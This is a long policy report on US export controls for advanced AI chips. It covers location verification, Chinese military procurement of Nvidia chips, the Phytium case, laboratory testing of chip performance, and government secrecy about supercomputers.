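The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require companies to build location verification into the advanced chips they export. As introduced in 2025, it would also require them to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be.

Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre, so most proposals for locating chips rely on timing a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the signed number. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so a reply that takes t milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres from the server.

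Suppose the server timing the chip's replies is in Kuala Lumpur, about 1,900 kilometres from the nearest part of China. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, so it can't be in China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, would need at least 37 milliseconds. The chip's operator could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. A fake server with a copied label would fail the test because it has no key to sign with.

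Nvidia already has software for this kind of monitoring. Huang told senators that the company's Fleet Intelligence software helps "detect and prevent chip smuggling", as Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports. When Nvidia announced such software in December 2025, it said customers could choose whether to install it. A smuggler would choose not to, so voluntary monitoring mainly helps honest operators show that their chips are where they should be.

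Customers may not want an American company to know where their equipment is or when it is running. A timing check needs only the chip's identity and a rough distance, not the customer's data. But monitoring software can collect much more, including how hard each chip is working. A law could forbid sellers from collecting anything beyond the location, though foreign customers would have to trust the seller to obey it.

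Nvidia has also warned that built-in controls would give hackers a way in. This is a serious objection to a "kill switch" that could disable chips remotely, because an attacker who took it over could shut down hospitals or banks. The objection is weaker against a location check in which the chip only signs a number, because the chip doesn't have to accept commands, though any added software can contain faults. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about a supposed back door in the H20, and a legal requirement to report locations would give them another reason to steer buyers towards Huawei.

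The practical difficulties are harder to answer. If someone extracted a chip's key, a computer in Malaysia could use it to reply for a chip in Shanghai. Strong hardware protection makes extracting keys expensive, perhaps too expensive to repeat for thousands of chips, but chips already sold may not have that protection. Some lawful data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security, so those machines couldn't reply. A missing reply therefore wouldn't prove smuggling, but BIS could use it to decide where to send its few inspectors.

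Location checks would not prevent remote access. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check while it trained a model for a company in Beijing.

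## How do advanced chips pass between civilian and military users?

In the 1960s American missile and space programmes bought most integrated circuits, and civilian products began to use them once prices fell. Today sales of phones and data-centre equipment fund each new generation of chipmaking technology, and the American and Chinese armed forces adapt what civilian companies develop. Units of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have openly advertised for Nvidia chips, and some want to run AI models that Chinese companies trained on such chips. There is still dispute over whether this justifies controls on every buyer in China or only on military ones.

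### Who paid for the first chips

When American companies began selling integrated circuits in 1961, few commercial customers would pay the price. NASA and the Air Force would, because a smaller and more reliable guidance computer was worth a great deal in a spacecraft or a missile. NASA used the circuits in the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon, and the Air Force used them in the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The economist John Tilton published these figures for American production in a 1971 book on the industry:

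| Year | Share made for military and space programmes | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1964 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1966 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1968 | 37% | $2.33 |

The early orders gave manufacturers practice, which helped them raise yields and cut the average price by 95% in six years. At the lower prices, computer makers and other commercial buyers came to buy more than the government did.

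Governments now account for only 1 or 2% of world chip sales, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. Its figure covers all governments and Tilton's covers American production, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain such a large difference. TSMC earned 51% of its 2024 revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and PC processors, and 35% from smartphones. It spent about $30 billion on plant and equipment that year.

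Military orders are too small to support the cost of designing a chip for a leading node. If the design costs $500 million, it adds $5 to the cost of each phone when spread over 100 million phones, but $100,000 to the cost of each missile when spread over 5,000 missiles.

### How the US armed forces get chips

American weapons makers buy many ordinary commercial chips. For sensitive parts, the Defense Department accredits "trusted suppliers" for each step from design to packaging, after vetting their premises and staff. The programme began in 2004 with IBM's factories, which GlobalFoundries took over in 2015. GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018, so it can't make the most advanced chips. TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter in Taiwan, according to a Washington Post report republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021).

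The Secure Enclave programme is meant to give defence and intelligence agencies an American source of advanced chips. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion under the programme, and in August 2025 it used some of that money to help pay for a stake of about 10% in the company. Intel still needs commercial customers, because military orders alone would not keep a leading factory busy.

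The Defense Department can rent computing that doesn't have to happen on board a weapon. In December 2022 it awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. Its data centres therefore rely largely on the same hardware as civilian ones, apart from specialised chips whose performance the government keeps secret.

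Weapons themselves often contain much older chips. A part may have to work at any temperature from −55°C to 125°C and withstand vibration or radiation. Engineers test the chip, then the software, then the whole weapon, and must repeat much of that work if they change the chip. The F-22 fighter entered service in 2005 with Intel processors designed around 1990. Commercial manufacturers stop making chips long before militaries retire the weapons that use them, so military programmes often stockpile spares.

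### Chips in weapons and chips in data centres

Limits on AI accelerators have little effect on missile computers, which have to be small, cool and sturdy and don't need data-centre chips. Chinese researchers led by Sun Ximing tested the Jetson TX2i, an Nvidia module designed for industrial machines, in a control system for an engine for hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The module costs a few hundred dollars and is outside US export controls, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The newspaper gives the module's peak speed as 1.26 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which would be a TPP of about 40, less than 1% of the main licensing limit.

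Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers install low-cost unrestricted Nvidia Jetson TX2i into hypersonic weapon* reports that the module cut the time for crucial calculations from seconds to 25 milliseconds. The work was research on engine control and, despite the headline, doesn't show that any missile in service carries the module.

Data-centre chips help armed forces design weapons and decide how to use them. Iain Boyd, an aerospace engineer at the University of Colorado, told the Washington Post that designers of a hypersonic missile have to analyse hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, which could take a decade without supercomputers. Intelligence analysts can use AI to search images or translate intercepted messages, and planners can use it to compare courses of action. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA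 requests from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for decision support, better sensors and software that combines data from many sources.

The H20 runs language models well but is a poor choice for much weapons simulation. Physical simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models work with 16 bits or fewer. The H20 does only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with at least 34 trillion for the H100.

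### What Chinese military purchase records show

Chinese military units publish some of their purchase requests and contract awards so that companies can compete for the business. *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 of these records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips. The study found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

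Ninety-seven chips would fill about a dozen servers. But according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, the researchers could not see the nearly 2,000 classified contracts that the PLA also awarded between March and December 2020, and they could not confirm that suppliers delivered the chips.

CSET found that the PLA bought chips through Chinese intermediaries, and concluded that American officials would struggle to identify and police so many of them. It proposed controls based on a chip's features instead of the buyer's identity. BIS adopted that approach four months later but applied it to all of China. This was closer to the embargo that CSET had warned would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry.

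*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) revisited the suppliers for CSET with a larger sample of 2,857 PLA award notices for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked some of the results by hand. The notices named 1,560 winners, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

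State-owned companies and defence-linked institutes made up 11 of the 15 most frequent contract winners. However, nearly three-quarters of the 338 winners were companies that reported no state ownership, which a list of known defence contractors would not include. Most of these companies were not under US sanctions. The contracts were mostly small, averaging about $256,000 among the 2,090 notices that gave a price.

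The sample leaves out classified purchases and some notices from early 2023. The study also relies on companies' own accounts of who owns them, so some suppliers that appear private may have hidden state ties. Because "AI-related" covers everything from software to robots, the study is better evidence about who supplies the PLA than about how many chips it buys.

The largest published sample for chips comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

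These counts cannot prove all that the title claims. A record may be a request that no supplier met, and some of the A100 records may date from before the October 2022 controls. *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, The Wire China's article on the same study, more cautiously describes the PLA as seeking the chips. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages, which suggests the controls made buying harder.

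The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 computers, which the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) ordered from the distributor Digital China for about $55 million. That sum would buy at most 1,570 H100s at the price in the Lui case, about $35,000 a chip including the server. A cluster of that size could do serious research but is far too small to train the largest AI models.

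Newer records show that restricted chips still reach Chinese institutions. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. A state telecommunications institute, for example, bought four A100s for a communications platform.

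C4ADS considers these purchases a possible route to the military, but its published examples have civilian purposes and mostly indirect military links. Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090s to control a container terminal remotely, which had not yet led to a contract. The concern was that the university had also supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence company.

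### Routes to military users

After 1978, Chinese leaders encouraged defence companies to make civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. This policy also encourages civilian companies to supply the armed forces. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether it had caused the growth in private suppliers, some of which may simply have wanted the business.

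Chinese universities do both civilian and military work. Seven of them have such close links to the defence industry that they are known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence". In 2019, between 13% and 26% of employed graduates from six of the seven worked for Chinese defence contractors, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. Most graduates went elsewhere, and a server on one of these campuses could support a missile project or an ordinary engineering course.

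All seven universities are on the Entity List, but companies in China can lawfully sell them some less powerful Nvidia products made outside the United States. The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found at least 23 that had won bids since 2022 to supply listed or military-linked buyers. The average contract was worth about $250,000. The awards don't prove that the partners delivered anything, and only some of the tenders specified Nvidia chips or their equivalent. Nvidia says that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives its products.

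Intermediaries can conceal a military buyer, as they did with the Sun server that reached NUDT in 1997. WireScreen identified 374 suppliers, from large listed companies to single-employee firms that existed only to bid on one buyer's contracts. Some had switched from trading food to distributing GPUs. Military units also asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so the purchase would look domestic.

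A military unit can also rent computing power. The PLA's logistics force awarded the computing company Paratera a contract worth about $2.8 million to supply GPU time by the hour. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, so there is no shipment for customs officers to stop. The H200 licensing policy bars military users from remote access, but it relies on Chinese cloud companies to refuse them.

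AI models let the PLA benefit from restricted chips that it never uses. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe military requests for systems built on DeepSeek's models. One unit wanted to translate documents and analyse flight paths, and another wanted to control a group of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the armed forces can download them without a contract or the company's knowledge.

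Military research can require only a few advanced chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s to run two models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The larger model fits on two H100s, so sixteen could run eight copies of it. The laboratory did not have to pay for the far greater computing power the developers needed to train the models.

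### The Phytium case

Phytium, a processor designer in Tianjin, presents itself as an ordinary commercial company. A state electronics group, the city government and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin founded it in 2014. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) runs the center, and the United States added both to its Entity List in 2015.

Phytium designed its processors with American software, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Some went into a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. An army general runs the centre, and the United States put it on the Entity List in 1999. Former American officials and Western analysts told the Washington Post that the centre used the machine to simulate hypersonic missiles. Its scientists published papers in 2018 and 2019 about calculations run on Phytium chips, but the papers don't discuss hypersonic weapons.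 There is therefore strong public evidence that a military laboratory used the chips, but weaker evidence of what it used them for.

Alchip, the Taiwanese company that completed Phytium's designs and dealt with TSMC, said that Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use. TSMC said it did not know of any of its products being destined for military use. Neither statement is much evidence of what happened to the chips after they arrived in China.

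On 8 April 2021, the day after the newspaper's report appeared, BIS put Phytium and six other supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licence applications. Its notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), said they had obtained American items for activities that supported China's military modernisation or weapons programmes. The listing did not legally require TSMC to stop making Phytium's chips, because BIS had not extended the foreign direct product rule to Phytium. TSMC stopped anyway for political reasons, according to The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles*. The article adds that Alibaba's new server processor, which TSMC also made, could end up in military systems in the same way.

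American design software also reached Phytium's military partner, NUDT. Cadence exported tools to a front name for NUDT at least 59 times up to September 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). Cadence also supplied Phytium without the required licences until 2021, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025), which cites court papers. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140.6 million in total. The Congressional Research Service gives $213 million, apparently because it added the criminal and administrative penalties without subtracting credits for the overlap.

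The listing disrupted Phytium's business but did not end it. In 2023 the company produced the S5000C, which Phytium's *China Before China* calls China's first fully domestic server processor. Phytium has also reported selling more than 10 million processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker Phytium sells over 10 million homegrown CPUs*. The S5000C helps run the international airport in Urumqi, so restrictions on Phytium also affect civilian customers.

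Today's AI chip limits, including the threshold of 4,800 TPP per chip, would not have covered Phytium's earlier processors. The company's 64-core chip had a peak speed of about 0.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 38. About 1,700 of these chips would give a computer a peak speed of one petaflop, the scale of the aerodynamics centre's machine. Controls on named organisations or on supercomputers could cover such a project.

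### Can a civilian sale be kept from the military?

According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS once waived licence requirements for some dual-use exports even to Chinese military companies, if the goods were for non-military purposes. Supporters of broad controls think that civilian and military uses cannot be kept separate. A chip that a university or cloud company buys for civilian work can serve a military customer the next day, and an AI model can pass to the armed forces without any transfer of hardware. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China needs American chips to remain competitive in AI, and that Washington can use this dependence to slow China's military progress.

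Nvidia argues that the PLA doesn't need its products. The company told The Wire China that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use". Jensen Huang has also said that the PLA can't rely on American chips for security reasons. Many of the military requests that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology. But others name Nvidia chips, so at least some units still prefer them or need the software that runs on them.

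The known quantities support Nvidia's point about scale. The research firm IDC counted more than 1.9 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2025 and gave Chinese suppliers about 35% of the market, according to China Daily (2026). That would be about 665,000 chips if IDC measured the share by number. If each of WireScreen's roughly 540 records was for 100 chips, the total over seven years would be 54,000. That is 8% of what Chinese suppliers would have shipped in those six months, and well below the central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone.

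This comparison has weaknesses because many Chinese chips are slower than an H100, classified purchases could be much larger than public ones, and demand may grow as the PLA puts more AI into service. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their documents how extensively the PLA uses American chips. Still, the Chinese government can give the armed forces first claim on available chips, so civilian companies would run short first, and only a severe shortage would leave a military laboratory without sixteen accelerators.

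Broad controls are therefore a weak way to deny the PLA small numbers of chips. They are more likely to affect the models it uses, because civilian developers need large amounts of computing power to train those. If the controls leave DeepSeek or Alibaba with worse models, the PLA gets worse models too, unless it can find good ones elsewhere, as it often can. The 70-billion-parameter model that the PLA laboratory wanted was probably one that DeepSeek had built on Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. The PLA would also lose less on tasks that don't need the best available model, which may include translation and document searches.

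If civilian and military uses are inseparable, there is good reason to reject a system that relies on screening buyers, but that alone doesn't justify a countrywide ban. The ban must also reduce what the PLA can actually get, and its military benefit must outweigh the harm to civilian users and American suppliers. Sam Bresnick of CSET has said that "there's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy" (CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*).

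If military demand is small and easily met, narrow controls can't be expected to keep many chips from the PLA either, since a few thousand chips are easier to smuggle than a few hundred thousand. Narrow controls can still keep American companies from knowingly equipping a weapons laboratory, make large installations harder to build and cut off the manufacturer's support, and they burden civilian customers much less than a broad ban would. On this view, supporters of a broad ban have to defend it as a way to slow Chinese AI as a whole and accept that most of the people it affects have nothing to do with the PLA.

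## How does secrecy about performance affect the rules?

A limit of 4,800 TPP works only if officials know how fast a chip is. To judge whether the limit is still useful, they also need to know what chips China can make itself. Companies and governments often have reasons to hide both. A seller may want its chip to stay below the limit, and a Chinese supercomputing centre may want to stay off the Entity List. The US government may not want to reveal which computers its own weapons designers and code-breakers use.

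### What sellers declare

BIS does not measure most of the chips it regulates. Its definition of TPP uses a chip's highest theoretical speed, which BIS assumes is the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That works fairly well for a chip on general sale, because a company that understated the speed to BIS would have to understate it to its customers too. A custom chip, such as the die TSMC made for Sophgo, has no brochure, which is partly why the 2025 foundry rule relied on transistor counts instead.

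Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required independent tests of H200s and comparable chips bound for China. The applicant declares the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use, and explains any changes since the product's launch. A laboratory must confirm every figure except peak power use before a shipment leaves the United States. The tests guard against manufacturers that falsify a chip's figures or improve the chip without renaming it.

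The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. But the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that fails too many shipments may lose customers. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

Every shipment has to go through the laboratory, which may test a sample that it picks itself. If it tests 100 chips from a shipment of 10,000, and 100 of the 10,000 are faster than declared, it has about a 64% chance of picking at least one of them. If only ten are faster, the chance is below 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a whole batch with the wrong specifications but likely to miss a few substituted chips. Missing them is tolerable, since ten faster chips would add little to a purchase of 10,000.

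Deciding what to measure is harder, because no real program keeps a chip at its theoretical maximum. If a chip with a true TPP of 24,000 reached 80% of its maximum in a test, it would score 19,200 and seem to be under the ceiling of 21,000. To rule this out, the laboratory has to establish how many arithmetic units the chip has and how fast they run, which probably requires design information from the manufacturer. AMD's MI325X is less than 1% below the ceiling, so a speed test alone could not confirm that it is under the limit.

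A test also measures a chip's performance only at the time of the test. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a software lock that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia then accidentally released a driver that removed the lock. A manufacturer can instead disable part of a chip by altering its circuits, which is much harder to undo, but a laboratory would have to check which method the manufacturer had used.

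The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the policy that the tests would verify a chip's "performance and security". But the rule requires laboratories to confirm technical capabilities and functions, and the figures it lists all concern performance. Security would be much harder to certify. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warns that neither electrical tests nor reverse engineering can reliably detect unwanted changes to a chip's design. Chinese officials who suspect a back door in an Nvidia chip would have the same difficulty confirming it.

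### What the US government keeps secret

BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters, because the requirement applies once BIS informs the exporter. BIS used them for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and for an AMD chip in August 2022, six weeks before it published the first countrywide rule, and again for the H20 in April 2025. The public heard about the letters because Nvidia has to tell its shareholders about events that could affect its profits, whereas a privately owned company might have said nothing.

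A letter from BIS takes effect at once and gives buyers no time to stockpile. But it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can lawfully sell an equivalent chip until it gets a letter too. BIS may also disqualify a testing laboratory by private letter, and the laboratory's other customers may keep sending it chips unless BIS tells them as well.

The Export Control Reform Act keeps most information about licence applications confidential. Companies want this because publishing an application can reveal their customers and prices to competitors. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether BIS is enforcing the January 2026 cap on sales to China. The cap depends on how many of the same chips the seller has shipped to American customers. A law passed in August 2025 requires BIS to give congressional committees a yearly report on applications to supply listed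 organisations in China and other Country Group D:5 countries, but many Chinese buyers are not listed.

The reasons for a limit may be secret too. If the government announced that a certain missile calculation needed a computer of a certain speed, it would tell foreign missile designers what to buy. The 1995 Stanford study came close to this when it published the speeds that various military tasks required. BIS has mostly avoided the problem with AI chips by basing its limits on commercial products such as the A100. These limits reveal little about American weapons, but as a result outsiders cannot tell what a TPP limit of 4,800 is supposed to prevent.

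Secrecy can also hide the lack of a good reason for a rule. For example, officials could not explain the 1996 limit for military buyers to GAO. Public comments can expose such weaknesses, and exporters' complaints about the 2022 speed formula helped BIS write a clearer one. BIS issued the January 2026 rule without asking for comments, as the Export Control Reform Act allows.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office orders an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers publication harmful to national security. Roughly 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption device, and the government withdrew it after his university protested. A secrecy order can delay the spread of an American invention, but it can't stop engineers in China from developing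 the same thing independently.

### Supercomputers that China did not enter

The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers relies on owners to volunteer their results. China stopped entering its best new machines, probably partly to avoid sanctions, since BIS had cited Tianhe-2 when it put the machine's builders and users on the Entity List in 2015. According to Jon Peddie Research, China's last submission before 2026 was in 2019.

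Some information about the machines became public because their users wanted credit for their research. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation on a new Sunway machine that had never appeared in the TOP500 ranking. Their paper reported a speed of 1.2 exaflops (1.2 million trillion operations a second) with 32-bit numbers. TOP500 tests 64-bit arithmetic, so this figure does not show where the machine would have ranked.

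Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500 ranking, told Chik in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that the missing Chinese machines distorted the ranking's historical record. China still had more machines on the list then than any other country. By June 2026 it had 30, fewer than Germany's 41, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Anyone who relied on the list alone might conclude that Chinese supercomputing had collapsed.

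That same month LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen that was new to the list, took first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, which is about 80% of its theoretical maximum and 22% faster than the American machine El Capitan, which came second. LineShine was still first in November. Tom's Hardware reports that an analyst, Addison Snell, told Reuters he was surprised less by the speed than by China's decision to disclose it. The Express Tribune (2026) suggests that China's likely motive was to gain recognition for its chip designers.

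A published result can reveal much about the chips. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists LineShine with 13,789,440 cores and 304 cores in each LX2 processor, which implies 45,360 processors. Dividing the system's theoretical maximum of 2.736 exaflops by that number gives about 60 trillion 64-bit operations a second per processor, or a TPP of about 3,860. The true TPP may be higher, because BIS counts a chip's best result at any bit length and many chips do disproportionately well with shorter numbers.

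LineShine's first place in the TOP500 ranking does not mean it is the best machine for AI. Experts quoted by Reuters cautioned that the ranking's main test is a poor guide to AI performance (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). LineShine also has no GPUs (Fortune, 2026). On TOP500's companion test, which depends more on moving data, it reached 0.022 exaflops, the best result of any machine listed but only 1% of its main score.

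American owners also hide machines or don't bother to enter them in the ranking. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois refuses to take part, according to The Next Platform (2025), and most large cloud companies don't take part either. The Express Tribune cites a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who found that the AI company xAI's Colossus machine was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. The ranking therefore understates both countries' computing power, and nobody can use it to measure the gap between them.

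### The Huawei Mate 60 Pro

Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro phone on sale on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Huawei did not say who had made the processor. Bloomberg asked TechInsights, a Canadian company, to take the phone apart. TechInsights identified the processor as the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it must have relied on repeated DUV exposures.

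In a teardown, engineers dissolve the chip's packaging and photograph the die, which often carries its designer's markings. They then remove the layers one at a time, or cut through them, and use an electron microscope to measure the spacing between transistors and between wires. They learn more from these measurements than from the node label. They can usually work out who made the chip and with what process by comparing the measurements with those of chips from known factories.

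The phone proved that SMIC could make such a processor, but not how many it could make or at what cost. If 90% of the chips on a wafer work, each good one costs a third as much as it would if only 30% worked, but buyers can't see that difference in the finished phone. Raimondo told Congress that September that her department had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". Her statement was consistent with the teardown, but it became harder to maintain after Huawei sold millions of phones.

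TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a cryptocurrency mining machine in 2022. A mining chip repeats one small circuit many times, so it is easier to make than a phone processor. Officials who knew of that chip had some warning of the Mate 60 Pro, but couldn't be sure that SMIC was ready to make a phone processor.

A product can also make a country look more advanced than it is. In December 2023 Huawei began selling a laptop with a 5-nanometre processor, and some observers thought SMIC had advanced another node. TechInsights took the laptop apart and found that TSMC had made the processor around 2020, before American rules cut Huawei off. Huawei had apparently kept it in stock for three years.

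### Satellite images and customs records

Researchers need a product to do a teardown, so they have less direct evidence about a factory that has not sold anything yet, or about a machine such as the EUV prototype that Reuters reported in December 2025.

Satellite images can show when a factory's construction began, how large its buildings are and whether it has a new power supply, but not which machines are inside. For data centres, researchers can count the cooling units and estimate how much electricity the site could use, but the computing power also depends on the chips, which the images do not show. If a site draws 100 megawatts and half of that goes to accelerators, it could run about 71,000 H100s at 700 watts each, with an aggregate TPP of 1.1 billion, or 125,000 H20s at 400 watts each, with an aggregate TPP of 0.3 billion.

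Customs records help analysts track imported chipmaking equipment. China publishes the value of these imports by type and country of origin, so analysts can see purchases rise before a new control takes effect. The records reveal little about performance, because one customs code can cover both an old lithography machine and a much better one. They also miss smuggled goods, which rarely have accurate labels, and may list a shipment as coming from a country it only passed through.

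These kinds of evidence are strongest when they agree and have different weaknesses. Large imports of tools, a finished factory and an identifiable chip in shops across China would together make a good case for volume production, which a single benchmark or photograph does not.

### The NSA's own machines

Governments might also have better chips than anyone can buy. If they did, limits based on commercial products would not account for the chips that mattered most. The best-documented case is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications.

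The NSA has ordered special computers since its creation in 1952. One of these was IBM's HARVEST, which the agency used from 1962 to 1976. According to *General and Special-Purpose Computers* (Hogan, 1986), a partly declassified study, HARVEST was ahead of its time when it arrived. By the time the agency retired it, large commercial computers were faster and more reliable. An official NSA history claims that the agency's computers were nearly always well ahead of others. But it also records that HARVEST cost more and ran more slowly than planned, and that the agency began buying commercial computers in the mid-1960s.

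Hogan warns against pushing technology to its limits for only one or a few machines, because development tends to take so long that outside companies catch up before the machine is ready. The NSA's LIGHTNING programme, for example, ran from 1958 to 1963 and aimed to make computers a thousand times faster. One of its candidates, the tunnel diode, switched very quickly but lost out to ordinary transistors. Another, a superconducting switch, never became as fast as its developers had hoped.

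The NSA built its own chip factory at Fort Meade, Maryland, between 1986 and 1990, at a cost of about $125 million. It did so because companies that could make its classified chips did not want to meet its security rules and delivery schedules, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995). The auditors found that the agency was not using the factory fully, and noted that a chip factory could become obsolete in about three years.

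By the late 1990s the plant was looking for customers in other agencies. It started about 1,000 wafers a month and made features no smaller than 500 nanometres, according to Rhea in *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*. Intel was by then selling processors with 250-nanometre features, so the plant did not have a technological lead. Part of its purpose was to make old components that commercial companies no longer wanted to produce.

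The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005) put the cost of modernising the plant at $1.7 billion and called this "beyond NSA's means". The NSA instead contracted with IBM, and the Pentagon paid to make IBM's factories secure enough for classified work. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) explains that from 2018 the arrangement could no longer guarantee the Pentagon chips below 12 nanometres.

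### Could there be a hidden lead?

It is very unlikely that a secret factory makes better general-purpose chips than TSMC. A leading factory now costs $20 billion or more. If a government spread that over five years and made 10,000 large chips a year, the building and equipment alone would cost $400,000 per chip, compared with about $35,000 for an H100 and its share of a server. Circuits Assembly reports that a Defense Science Board task force looked at a Pentagon-owned foundry and decided that it could not justify the capital cost.

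Besides money, the factory would need EUV machines, and ASML sells only a few dozen of them a year, to a handful of known customers. It would also need thousands of engineers and years of large production runs to raise its yield. A government could hide a laboratory that made a few experimental chips far more easily than a factory that supplied whole data centres.

A lead at one task is much more plausible, because a government can order a secret design from a commercial foundry. In 2016 a security researcher found papers about such a machine, WindsorGreen, on an unprotected server at New York University. The Intercept (2017) showed the papers to experts, who thought the NSA would use the machine to break codes. IBM expected WindsorGreen's chip to do at least twice the work of its predecessor in half the area. Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher, judged that WindsorGreen would far outperform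 any machine in the TOP500 at code-breaking, but the design would do badly at almost anything else.

WindsorGreen's chip used a 32-nanometre process, although Intel was already selling 22-nanometre processors in 2012, the date of the latest papers. So the machine's advantage came from a design that devoted nearly all its circuits to one job. Hogan explains the advantage of earlier special-purpose machines in the same way, since an ordinary processor leaves much of its circuitry idle at any moment, while a special-purpose one can use most of it.

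BIS's limits on AI chips would be a poor way to stop another country from building something like WindsorGreen. TPP counts multiplications and additions, so a chip that mainly compares and rearranges bits could score very low. Chinese foundries can also make 28-nanometre chips, which have smaller transistors than WindsorGreen's. The EAR cover code-breaking equipment under a separate entry.

Huang thought that a hundredfold gain in code-breaking speed would matter little against people who used modern encryption with long keys. If a machine has to try every possible key, adding seven binary digits to the key multiplies the work by 128 and cancels the gain. The machine would be most useful against old or weak encryption. It would not help its owner train an AI model or simulate a missile, so a lead in such specialised machines gives little reason to change the limits on AI chips.

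### When officials guess wrong

Suppose China can make chips with a TPP of 4,000 in large numbers, and a dangerous military task needs chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The reasoning of the 1995 Stanford test implies that the limit should be between the two. The table shows what happens if officials misjudge the performance of the Chinese chips and set the limit at or slightly above their estimate.

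| Officials' estimate of Chinese chips | Limit they set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (correct) | 5,000 | China can't buy chips for the military task, and American companies can sell anything China already makes |
| 2,000 | 2,500 | American companies lose sales of chips between 2,500 and 4,000, which Chinese companies supply instead |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | China buys chips between 6,000 and 8,000 and can do the task for the first time |

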